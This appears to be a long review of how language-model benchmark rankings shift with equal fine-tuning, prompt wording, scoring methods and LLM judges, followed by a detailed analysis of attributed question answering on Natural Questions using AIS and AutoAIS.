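Most people use a model as released and will never fine-tune it. For them, plenty of practice during development makes a model a better product, and an evaluation that cancels this advantage seems to ignore a difference that matters. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend evaluating models both directly and after equal training, and say the latter measures a model's potential rather than its present performance.

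In this invented example, the two quantities favour different models:

| | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 |
| Model B | 64 | 78 |

Someone who wants to run a model unchanged on this task should choose A. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should probably choose B, if its task resembles the test. A researcher comparing pretraining methods also needs the second column, because the first mixes the effects of pretraining and practice.

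The objection is weaker if the user's task differs from the benchmark. Practice at picking one of four letters raises an MMLU score, but few people ask a chatbot four-option questions. Practice on word problems is more likely to carry over to the arithmetic people need. The average tau of 0.52 between benchmarks before training suggests a ranking on one test is only a rough guide to the ranking on another. A user who can't fine-tune is therefore better off comparing the released models on examples of the intended task than relying on either column.

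Equal training may also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game between developers who can tune their models for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. With equal tuning before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

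Such a benchmark requires permission to fine-tune every model, and some commercial providers don't make that easy. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers, but until the providers change their policies, evaluators can compare those models only as released.

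## One leaderboard, many prompts: how rankings move and how much is the scorer's doing

Most leaderboards compare models as released, with one prompt per benchmark, so small details of that prompt could change the ranking. The ranking can also change because the scoring program fails to recognise correct answers, even when each model answers equally well under every prompt.

### Formats with the same meaning

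In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts. Using a grammar like the one Jeong and colleagues later used, they changed punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering while keeping the exemplars and their order fixed. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and computed the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst's.

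The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. On a task about types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, but it was tested with 320 formats instead of ten, which makes extreme results more likely.

When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one prompt layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

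Even here, the effect of prompt format depended on the scoring method. Changing one element of a format moved accuracy by five points or more in 24% of cases when a program matched the start of the output against the answer. It did so in 11% of cases when the evaluators instead took the valid option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

### Brittlebench: typos, padding and paraphrases

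Most of those models are small or had no instruction tuning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones: six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered benchmark questions in four ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Word-level changes include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to the start and end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. For paraphrasing, GPT-4o reworded the question.

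The table shows how many points each model lost to the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks without exemplars.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
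| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model, but the default settings were harsh, giving each word a 50% chance of a typo. The questions seem to have remained answerable, since an LLM judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost crucial information. Chain of thought helped only slightly, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

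A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap of two neighbours as a change. The Spearman rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.94. Without exemplars, padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models substantially, giving correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed the order less, giving 0.87 to 0.91.

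With few-shot prompts the rankings were steadier, at 0.73 for the same padding and 0.95 to 0.96 for the milder changes. But even the mildest changes altered the order on about half the tasks, and padding a few-shot prompt lowered performance by up to 27%.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers question $D$ correctly under alteration $P$, and 0 otherwise. Then

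$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if changing the prompt often changes whether the model gets the same question right. A question that the model gets right under every alteration adds nothing to the second term, while one it gets right half the time adds 0.25, the maximum. The second term made up about half of the variance for most open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds on the prompt's effect, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and so could not separate that effect from random variation between runs.

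### HELM with structured prompts

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would change a public leaderboard. They ran six models on seven benchmarks using HELM, the framework behind Mai and Liang's re-run of MMLU. They compared the standard prompt, which had no exemplars and did not ask for reasoning, with four prompts built in DSPy, a library for constructing prompts. One put the same instruction in a structured template, and another also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two came from automatic searches that also selected exemplars.

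| Model | HELM prompt | Chain of thought, no exemplars | Best prompt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

Using each model's best prompt raised average accuracy by six points and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. The gap between the top two models shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4, but the order of the six models averaged over all the benchmarks stayed the same. Some of the changes on single benchmarks are within the margin of error, such as on MMLU-Pro, where o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude to 2.2 behind on 1,000 questions. On GPQA, the gap between these two models widened from 0.6 points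 to 4.3.

The gains differed mainly because o3 Mini is the only one of the six models that reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. HELM gave every model the same prompt, but in effect only o3 Mini worked through the problems. The difference is clearest on MedCalc-Bench, where a model has to calculate a value from a patient's notes. With the HELM prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 21.0%. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Claude rose to 35.3% while o3 Mini barely changed, at 34.2%. Qwen3 4B gained most, partly because it started lowest.

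Some of the gain did not come from reasoning. Moving the same instruction into the DSPy template raised Llama 3.3 70B's GPQA score from 40.4% to 55.8%, and asking for reasoning then added nothing. This suggests that the original layout either made the model's answers less accurate or produced answers that HELM could not parse.

Prompts from the automatic searches averaged 66.3%, against 66.2% for plain chain of thought. The gain may be this small partly because the searches compared prompts on few questions, as did Jeong and colleagues' search for medical models. For MMLU-Pro there were only 35 validation questions, and one search chose a prompt for Llama that scored 56.5% on the test, eight points below the HELM prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that even 200 questions can be too few. They compared 20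 prompts for a small Mistral model on five random samples of 200 MMLU questions, and a different prompt came first on each sample.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that much of this sensitivity may come from how evaluators score answers. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They gave each model 12 differently worded prompts per benchmark, then scored the answers first conventionally and then with an LLM judge that saw the question, the reference answer and the model's response.

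The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts. A high value means the models rank in nearly the same order whichever prompt the evaluator picks.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

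The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no conventional scorer; the correlation under the judge was 0.81. Hua and colleagues also report correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 under the judge for all seven models on the three multiple-choice tests (the first three rows). Those figures are less informative because the commercial models are easy to rank above the small open ones.

Individual models' scores also varied less across prompts with the judge. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

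The multiple-choice results, however, do not isolate the effect of the scorer. For those tests, the conventional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so the model writes no answer that a program could misread. The judge grades a written answer, so switching to it changes how the model answers as well as how the evaluator scores it. These rows show that written answers depend less on the prompt than option probabilities do, which is still a good reason to prefer them. NarrativeQA is better evidence about scoring, because the conventional method there counts words shared with the reference and can miss a correct paraphrase. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions did as well as the judge.

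These results conflict with *Brittlebench* less than they seem to, because Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts but did not add typos or padding. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing the question also lowered scores only slightly, by at most 1.2 points for the open models and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. The large losses came from typos and padding. Scoring may also explain some of the padding losses, since the models had to reply with an option letter and padding could make them reply in another form.

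Wording still changes the answers to individual questions. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. Gemma-2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Because people did the grading, a scoring error can't explain these changes. The total score can stay stable if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

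Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found the same pattern when they asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out across all the questions. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable measure of a model's average accuracy but of little use for predicting whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

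### Exact match and human judgement

For free-text answers, the scorer can matter far more than the prompt. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) used people to grade 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark drawn from Natural Questions. The systems included InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model that answered from memory, and DPR and EMDR², retrieval-based systems developed for such benchmarks.

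| System | Exact match | LLM judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no exemplars | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 exemplars | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT without exemplars ranks last by exact match, 33 points behind DPR, but leads DPR by 13 points when people judge the answers. Instruction tuning trained InstructGPT to reply to people, so it often answered in sentences. If the reference is "1995", exact match gives "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" a score of zero. DPR copies a short span from a passage, so its answers usually have the same form as the references.

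Across all 12 systems, people accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half expressed a reference answer in different words. A fifth answered questions with several acceptable answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Most of the rest involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. Only a tenth of the 493 were full sentences containing the reference answer, though the share was presumably larger for InstructGPT.

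The two InstructGPT rows also show how scoring can inflate the effect of a prompt. Adding exemplars raised exact match by 21.3 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4.4, a difference that could be due to chance with 301 questions. Most of the exact-match gain came from shorter answers rather than more correct ones.

The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human grading for five systems. On Natural Questions, one system ranked last under string matching (50.7%) but third under human grading (70.3%). On TriviaQA, both methods ranked all five systems in the same order. TriviaQA lists many alternative forms of each answer, which probably helps.

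An LLM judge's ranking of Kamalloo and colleagues' 12 systems was much closer to the human ranking than exact match's was (Kendall's tau of 0.75 versus 0.23). But the judge put InstructGPT without exemplars nine points ahead of the version with exemplars, while people put it four points behind. Without exemplars, the model wrote longer answers with more invented detail. Of its wrong answers, 47 contained claims that the annotators could not trace to a source, and the judge accepted 30 of them. The judge was InstructGPT itself, which may have made it more lenient. GPT-4, a stronger judge, accepted only nine.

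### Rewording the judge's prompt

When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scores on ARC-Challenge barely changed, but they did not test different wordings of the judge's prompt.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* ranked the same four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, using five versions of each judge prompt, the original and four paraphrases. For the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2 questions, Kendall's tau between the rankings from two wordings averaged 0.18. Ignoring ties, this means two wordings disagreed about which model was better for an average of 41% of model pairs. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. But on one set of everyday dialogues, all five wordings gave the same ranking.

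Oddly, the ranking was less stable for factual answers than for open-ended dialogue. The most likely reason is that the four models were nearly tied, since SQuAD v2 is easy for models of this generation. The judge also rated correctness from 1 to 5, so a correct but wordy answer might get a 4 under one wording and a 5 under another. Such small shifts can reorder models this close.

Agreement between individual ratings under the five wordings also depended on the judge. The study measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For answer correctness, kappa ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen judge to 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80 across the study's tasks, so the best judge was about as consistent as people.

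The main finding of *Flaw or Artifact?* is consistent with these results. A judge with a fixed prompt can still show that the answering models are steady, and a yes-or-no verdict against a reference is probably less affected by wording than a five-point scale. But a ranking of models with close scores is not very reliable if it comes from a single judge prompt.

Averaging ratings over several wordings of the judge prompt brought them closer to human ratings on three datasets, none of which tests factual question answering. The default prompt's ratings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 with the human ratings, and averaging all five versions raised these to 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only ratings on which more than half of the versions agreed raised the correlation to as much as 0.63, but this presumably leaves out many of the hardest cases. On tasks with more than two possible ratings, 41% of cases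 had no such majority.

### Humanity's First Exam: the best current models

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail simple questions on a single try, so *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether they answer correctly every time. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants that change names, clause order or visual details but require the same skill. Each model answered every prompt six times.

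The strict score is the probability that a model gets all four prompts in a family right in four runs each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16:

$$\text{family pass}^4=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers in the six runs of prompt $j$. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, its score for that family falls from 1 to 1/3.

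| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models average 97% on a single try and 86% on the strict score. If their errors were independent, a model with a 97% success rate would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular prompts. The clustering is strongest in GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a 97.5% chance of getting all four runs of the same prompt right. That is almost equal to its single-try score, so it usually gets a given prompt either always right or always wrong.

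Wording alone may not explain the failures, because the variants are new questions, sometimes with different answers, and some may be harder. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant, but the models made few errors on the other three prompts. The strict score therefore reflects both sensitivity to small changes and differences in difficulty.

The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. On families without images, the nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97%. Individual human raters working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

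A single Gemini model with one judging prompt graded every answer. Another company's model reviewed the rejected answers and flagged only 3% as possibly correct. Rigid scoring is therefore unlikely to have caused the failures, though the review did not cover accepted answers.

The strict score widens the gaps between models but hardly changes their order. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score. Apart from one tie, only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models change places.

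Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, had a larger effect on the ranking. At the highest setting Kelly and colleagues tested, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Neon by 92.4% to 85.8% on the strict score. At low effort, Neon led by 86.8% to 74.3%. However, the two models reasoned by different amounts at low effort. Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens per answer and Astra used 14. The companies count tokens differently, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

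## Attributed question answering on Natural Questions: exact match and attribution disagree

A system can answer correctly but cite a passage that does not support the answer, and checking the answer alone will not detect this failure. Bohnet and colleagues defined attributed question answering as a task in which both the answer and the citation count, and tested more than 20 systems on it. The systems with the best attribution often did not have the highest exact match.

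### The task and three system designs

The system receives a question from Natural Questions and returns a short answer with one paragraph from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. For a question about the order in which Netflix's Marvel shows came out, a good output lists them from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher* and cites a paragraph that gives their dates.

Five raters judged the AIS of each output on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) introduced AIS, whose basic test is whether one can say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Here the statement combines question and answer, as in "According to this paragraph, the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago." The raters did not compare citations with a reference citation, because many paragraphs can support the same answer and Natural Questions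 annotators marked only one per question.

The systems follow three designs. In retrieve-then-read, a search component fetches passages using either BM25, which ranks them by the words they share with the question, or GTR, an embedding model. A reader model with about three billion parameters then writes the answer from one or more of those passages. In post-hoc retrieval, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM is prompted with 64 examples and answers without retrieved passages. The system then searches with the question and answer combined and cites one of the results. In LLM-as-retriever, a fine-tuned PaLM writes an answer and the URL of a Wikipedia page, and BM25 picks a paragraph from that page.

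The table shows the system with the highest AIS from each design. The standard errors of the AIS scores are about 1.5 points.

| Design | Exact match | AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| LLM-as-retriever | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The two measures rank the designs in opposite orders, but this depends on which retrieve-then-read system represents its design. Another version, which reads 50 passages, scores 53.3% on exact match and 63.3% on AIS, beating both other systems on both measures.

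### Bad references and bad citations

Exact match and AIS can disagree about an output for two unrelated reasons. A well-supported answer may fail to match because the reference answer is inadequate, or a matching answer may lack support because its citation is inadequate.

Bohnet and colleagues give three examples of the first kind, all of which score zero on exact match:

| Question | Reference | System's answer | Problem |
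|---|---|---|---|
| Who does Marge's voice on *The Simpsons*? | Julie Deborah Kavner | Julie Kavner | Inexact string |
| When did Clemson last win the national championship? | 2016 | 2018 | Stale reference |
| Where did the tea in the Boston Tea Party come from? | England, or the East India Company | China | Several valid answers |

Each cited paragraph supports the system's answer. The paragraph on Clemson's football team lists championship wins in 2016 and 2018, and the one on the Tea Party mentions the East India Company's right to sell tea from China.

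The best examples of the second kind of disagreement come from *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study that tested a retrieve-then-read system on questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. When asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, the system answered "Burmese", which matches the reference, but the passage it retrieved describes the Burmese language and never mentions the Marma. The model may have learned the answer in training or guessed it from the topic of the passage. Some other matches were probably lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions.

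Muller and colleagues found that between 7% (Telugu) and 47% (Japanese) of answers that matched the reference had no support in any passage the model had read. Of the answers that did not match, between 19% (Telugu) and 41% (Bengali) had support.

The Finnish results show how the two kinds can offset each other. If the system cites its top-ranked passage, 38.7% of all its answers have support, including 67.9% of the matching answers and 27.1% of the others. These figures imply that about 28% of the answers matched. Out of 100 Finnish answers, then:

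| | Passage supports the answer | Passage does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference | 19 | 9 |
| Answer does not match | 19 | 52 |

(The counts add up to 99 because of rounding.) The measures disagree on 28 of the 100 answers, although the overall scores would be 28% for exact match and 39% for AIS, which look fairly close. Half of the supported answers do not match a reference.

Better references can fix only the first kind of disagreement. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven models on CuratedTREC, an older set of questions whose references are patterns that accept several forms of an answer. The models ranked in the same order under human grading as under pattern matching, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But even a complete list of references would not reveal the problem with the citation in the Marma example, because the answer is correct.

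Human ratings of support also depend somewhat on the rater. Muller and colleagues had people judge translated versions of the same outputs, and the verdicts differed on 4% to 11% of them. One question was how many countries there are in the United States. The system answered "50" and cited a passage saying that the country consists of 50 states. Raters working in English accepted this, but those working in Telugu did not.

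### Answering from one passage or from fifty

Bohnet and colleagues varied how many passages the reader saw and how the system chose its citation. These results use the best search component, a version of GTR tuned on Natural Questions. The same kind of reader, trained with 50 passages per question, wrote all the answers.

| Passages read | Passage cited | Exact match | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one it read | 41.1% | 65.5% |
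| 50 | The top-ranked one | 53.3% | 51.0% |
| 50 | The highest-ranked one that contains the answer | 53.3% | 63.3% |

Exact match is 12.2 points higher in the second row than in the first, but AIS is 14.5 points lower. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the top-ranked passage covers only its design, while the 17th gives the date. A reader with all 50 passages can find the date, which raises exact match. If the system cites the top-ranked passage, though, the user gets a correct date with a citation that doesn't support it. A reader that sees only the top passage would miss this date, but when it does find an answer, that answer usually comes from the passage it cites.

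The third row keeps the answers from the second and changes only the citation. The system looks for its answer string in the 50 passages and cites the highest-ranked one that contains it. In the bridge example, it would now cite the 17th passage. AIS rises by 12.3 points while exact match, which ignores citations, stays the same.

The first and third rows differ by only 2.2 points on AIS, about one standard error of the difference. Reading more passages therefore did little by itself to lower attribution. Most of the drop in attribution in the second row came from a poor rule for choosing the citation.

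Searching for the answer string is still a crude test of support, because a passage can contain "Burmese" without answering the question. Muller and colleagues found that it correctly classified 86% to 90% of their passages, depending on the language, compared with 91% to 95% for an entailment model that worked from English translations. Most of the passages did not support the answer, so even rejecting every passage would have scored fairly well.

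With weaker search, reading 50 passages improved both measures, provided that the system cited a passage containing its answer:

| Search | Exact match, 1 passage → 50 | AIS, 1 passage → 50 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 20.2% → 45.6% | 26.0% → 48.5% |
| GTR without tuning | 38.9% → 52.9% | 53.8% → 60.0% |
| GTR tuned on Natural Questions | 41.1% → 53.3% | 65.5% → 63.3% |

BM25's top passage is often useless, so a reader model restricted to it often lacks the information it needs to answer. Exact match and AIS conflict here only when the top passage is usually good, and even then the drop in AIS may be due to chance.

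Changing how the reader was trained made exact match and attribution disagree more clearly. Bohnet and colleagues compared readers trained with one passage per question to readers trained with 50, when both answered from a single passage. Human raters did not judge all of these systems, so the table uses AutoAIS, the automatic estimate of AIS.

| Search | Exact match, trained on 1 → 50 | AutoAIS, trained on 1 → 50 |
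|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 27.7% → 20.2% | 16.6% → 23.7% |
| GTR without tuning | 40.0% → 38.9% | 47.2% → 53.2% |
| GTR tuned on Natural Questions | 46.0% → 41.1% | 58.8% → 66.3% |

With all three search methods, training on 50 passages lowered exact match and raised attribution. Human raters confirmed the attribution gain in the last row, where AIS rose from 58.7% to 65.5%. A likely reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a single training passage often lacks the reference answer, so the reader learns to answer from memory. With 50 passages, the answer usually appears in at least one of them, so the reader learns to copy it.

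### Similar exemplars and attribution

For post-hoc retrieval, Bohnet and colleagues chose PaLM's 64 exemplars in two ways. In the first, they drew 64 random question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions training set. In the second, they searched that whole set for the 64 questions most similar to the test question, as Medprompt does, but with BM25 instead of vectors.

They combined each set of exemplars with two search methods and two citation rules, which makes four pairs of systems:

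| Search and citation rule | Exact match, random → similar | AIS, random → similar | AIS gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, top result | 39.5% → 49.5% | 46.9% → 47.8% | 0.9 |
| BM25, result containing the answer | 39.5% → 49.5% | 48.6% → 49.1% | 0.5 |
| GTR, top result | 39.5% → 49.5% | 47.4% → 49.4% | 2.0 |
| GTR, result containing the answer | 39.5% → 49.5% | 51.9% → 55.6% | 3.7 |

Exact match is the same in every row because PaLM answers before the search begins. The ten-point rise in exact match is nearly as large as the 12 points that PaLM's developers gained by moving from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

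The AIS gains are much smaller, and none is clearly different from zero. Each AIS score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.2. The largest gain, 3.7 points, is only 1.7 times that. The true uncertainty may be a little smaller, since the systems answered the same questions. All four gains are positive, but they come from the same two sets of answers, so they don't count as four independent experiments. AutoAIS rose by 2.9 to 4.3 points. Attribution probably improved, but by well under ten points.

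The choice of exemplars also determines which design scores higher on exact match. The one-passage retrieve-then-read system scores 41.1%, while the best post-hoc system scores 39.5% with random exemplars and 49.5% with similar ones. On AIS, the post-hoc system trails in both cases, by 13.6 points with random exemplars and 9.9 with similar ones.

Exact match rose much more than AIS partly because a newly correct answer raises AIS only if the search finds a passage to support it. The best post-hoc system found support for 56% of its answers. If the ten extra points were all newly correct answers, supported at that rate, and the answers they replaced had no support, AIS would have risen by between five and six points. The observed gains were smaller, particularly with BM25, so some of the new matches probably replaced answers that were already acceptable but differed in form from the reference.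 In the experiment by Kamalloo and colleagues, giving InstructGPT exemplars similarly raised exact match far more than human-judged accuracy.

Similar exemplars may also contain the reference answer. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions from the open version of Natural Questions, which Bohnet and colleagues also used. They found that 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Copying the answer to the most similar training question scored 22.2% on exact match when a word-based search found that question, and 26.7% when an embedding model did.

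Copying can raise exact match without improving the answer. Suppose the training set contains a version of the Clemson question with the answer 2016. A model that would otherwise have given the supported answer, 2018, may instead copy 2016, which is outdated but matches the reference. Bohnet and colleagues did not report results separately for questions with near-duplicates, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point gain came from copying.

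### How well each measure tracks human ratings

Bohnet and colleagues report a Pearson correlation across systems of 0.45 between exact match and AIS, and 0.96 between AutoAIS and AIS. A correlation of 1 means that the systems' scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

The first figure is hard to reproduce. Across the 16 systems with human ratings in the paper's two ablation tables, the correlation between exact match and AIS is 0.68. It falls to 0.25 without the weakest system, which uses BM25 and has an exact match of 20.2% and an AIS of 26.0%. Exact match can thus be used to identify a very bad system, but it is a poor guide to attribution among the rest.

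Bohnet and colleagues found that AutoAIS's correlation with human ratings was much lower and more variable on single questions than across systems. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors of the same kind of checker, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, on 230 rated examples from Bohnet and colleagues' data, half of which had support. The checker wrongly accepted 7.8% of all the examples and wrongly rejected 7.0%, so about one verdict in seven was wrong.

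Such errors can largely cancel out in a system's total. Let $s$ be the true share of a system's answers that have support, $m$ the share of supported answers that the checker rejects, and $f$ the share of unsupported answers that it accepts. The expected AutoAIS score is

$$s(1-m)+(1-s)f = f+(1-m-f)\,s$$

In the balanced test, $m$ was about 14% and $f$ about 16%. If these rates were the same for every system, AutoAIS would rise by 0.7 points for each point of true AIS. The correlation would then be perfect apart from sampling noise, even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

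The error rates vary between systems. For the ten human-rated systems that use GTR without AutoAIS reranking, AutoAIS was within 3.2 points of the human score. For the seven that use BM25, AutoAIS scores averaged five points below the human scores, which exaggerates GTR's advantage. Among the post-hoc systems that use random exemplars and cite the top result, GTR beats BM25 by 4.3 points on AutoAIS but by only 0.5 on human ratings. Even with a correlation of 0.96 across systems that range from 26% to 66%, the errors can still be large enough to matter when two systems are close.

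The validation also applies only to short answers to factual questions. Li and colleagues tested the same checker on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions with longer answers. Its macro-F1, an average of its scores on supported and unsupported examples, fell from 85.2 to 54.5, close to the roughly 50 expected from guessing. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) reports an even sharper drop for a different entailment model. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a supported answer above an unsupported one, was 0.90 on the data from Bohnet and colleagues and 0.53 on a set of long answers. The failure was specific to that combination of model and dataset, since the model reached 0.80 on another set of long answers and a purpose-built checker scored 0.85 on the set where the model failed.

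LLM judges of long research reports also agree with experts more closely when comparing systems than when comparing individual reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), the rank correlation between a judge's scores and experts' preferences was 0.40 across systems and 0.25 across individual reports. These scores combine citation quality with the content of the report, so they are only indirect evidence about attribution.

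### Using AutoAIS to choose the citation

Bohnet and colleagues also used AutoAIS inside the system, to select the highest-scoring of the 50 retrieved passages. For post-hoc retrieval, this raised human-rated AIS from 55.6% to 59.0% without changing the answers.

The reranked retrieve-then-read system reached 71.4%, the highest AIS in the study. The results table places it beside the one-passage system at 65.5%, which suggests a gain of 5.9 points. But the reranked system has an exact match of 53.3%, like the systems that answer from 50 passages. The closest comparison is therefore probably with the 50-passage system at 63.3%, which puts the gain from reranking at 8.1 points. (The paper's description of the method has the reader answering from the selected passage, which would not explain the identical exact match.)

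AutoAIS is no longer a fair measure of a system that uses it this way, and Bohnet and colleagues leave those scores out of their table. The reranker looks for the passage with the highest score, so it also finds the passages that the checker accepts by mistake. Suppose that none of the 50 passages supports an answer and the checker wrongly accepts each one with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

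$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

In the earlier formula, reranking raises $f$ for this system but not for the others, so its AutoAIS score no longer fits the same line. The human ratings show this effect, since raters scored the reranked systems lower than their AutoAIS scores would predict.

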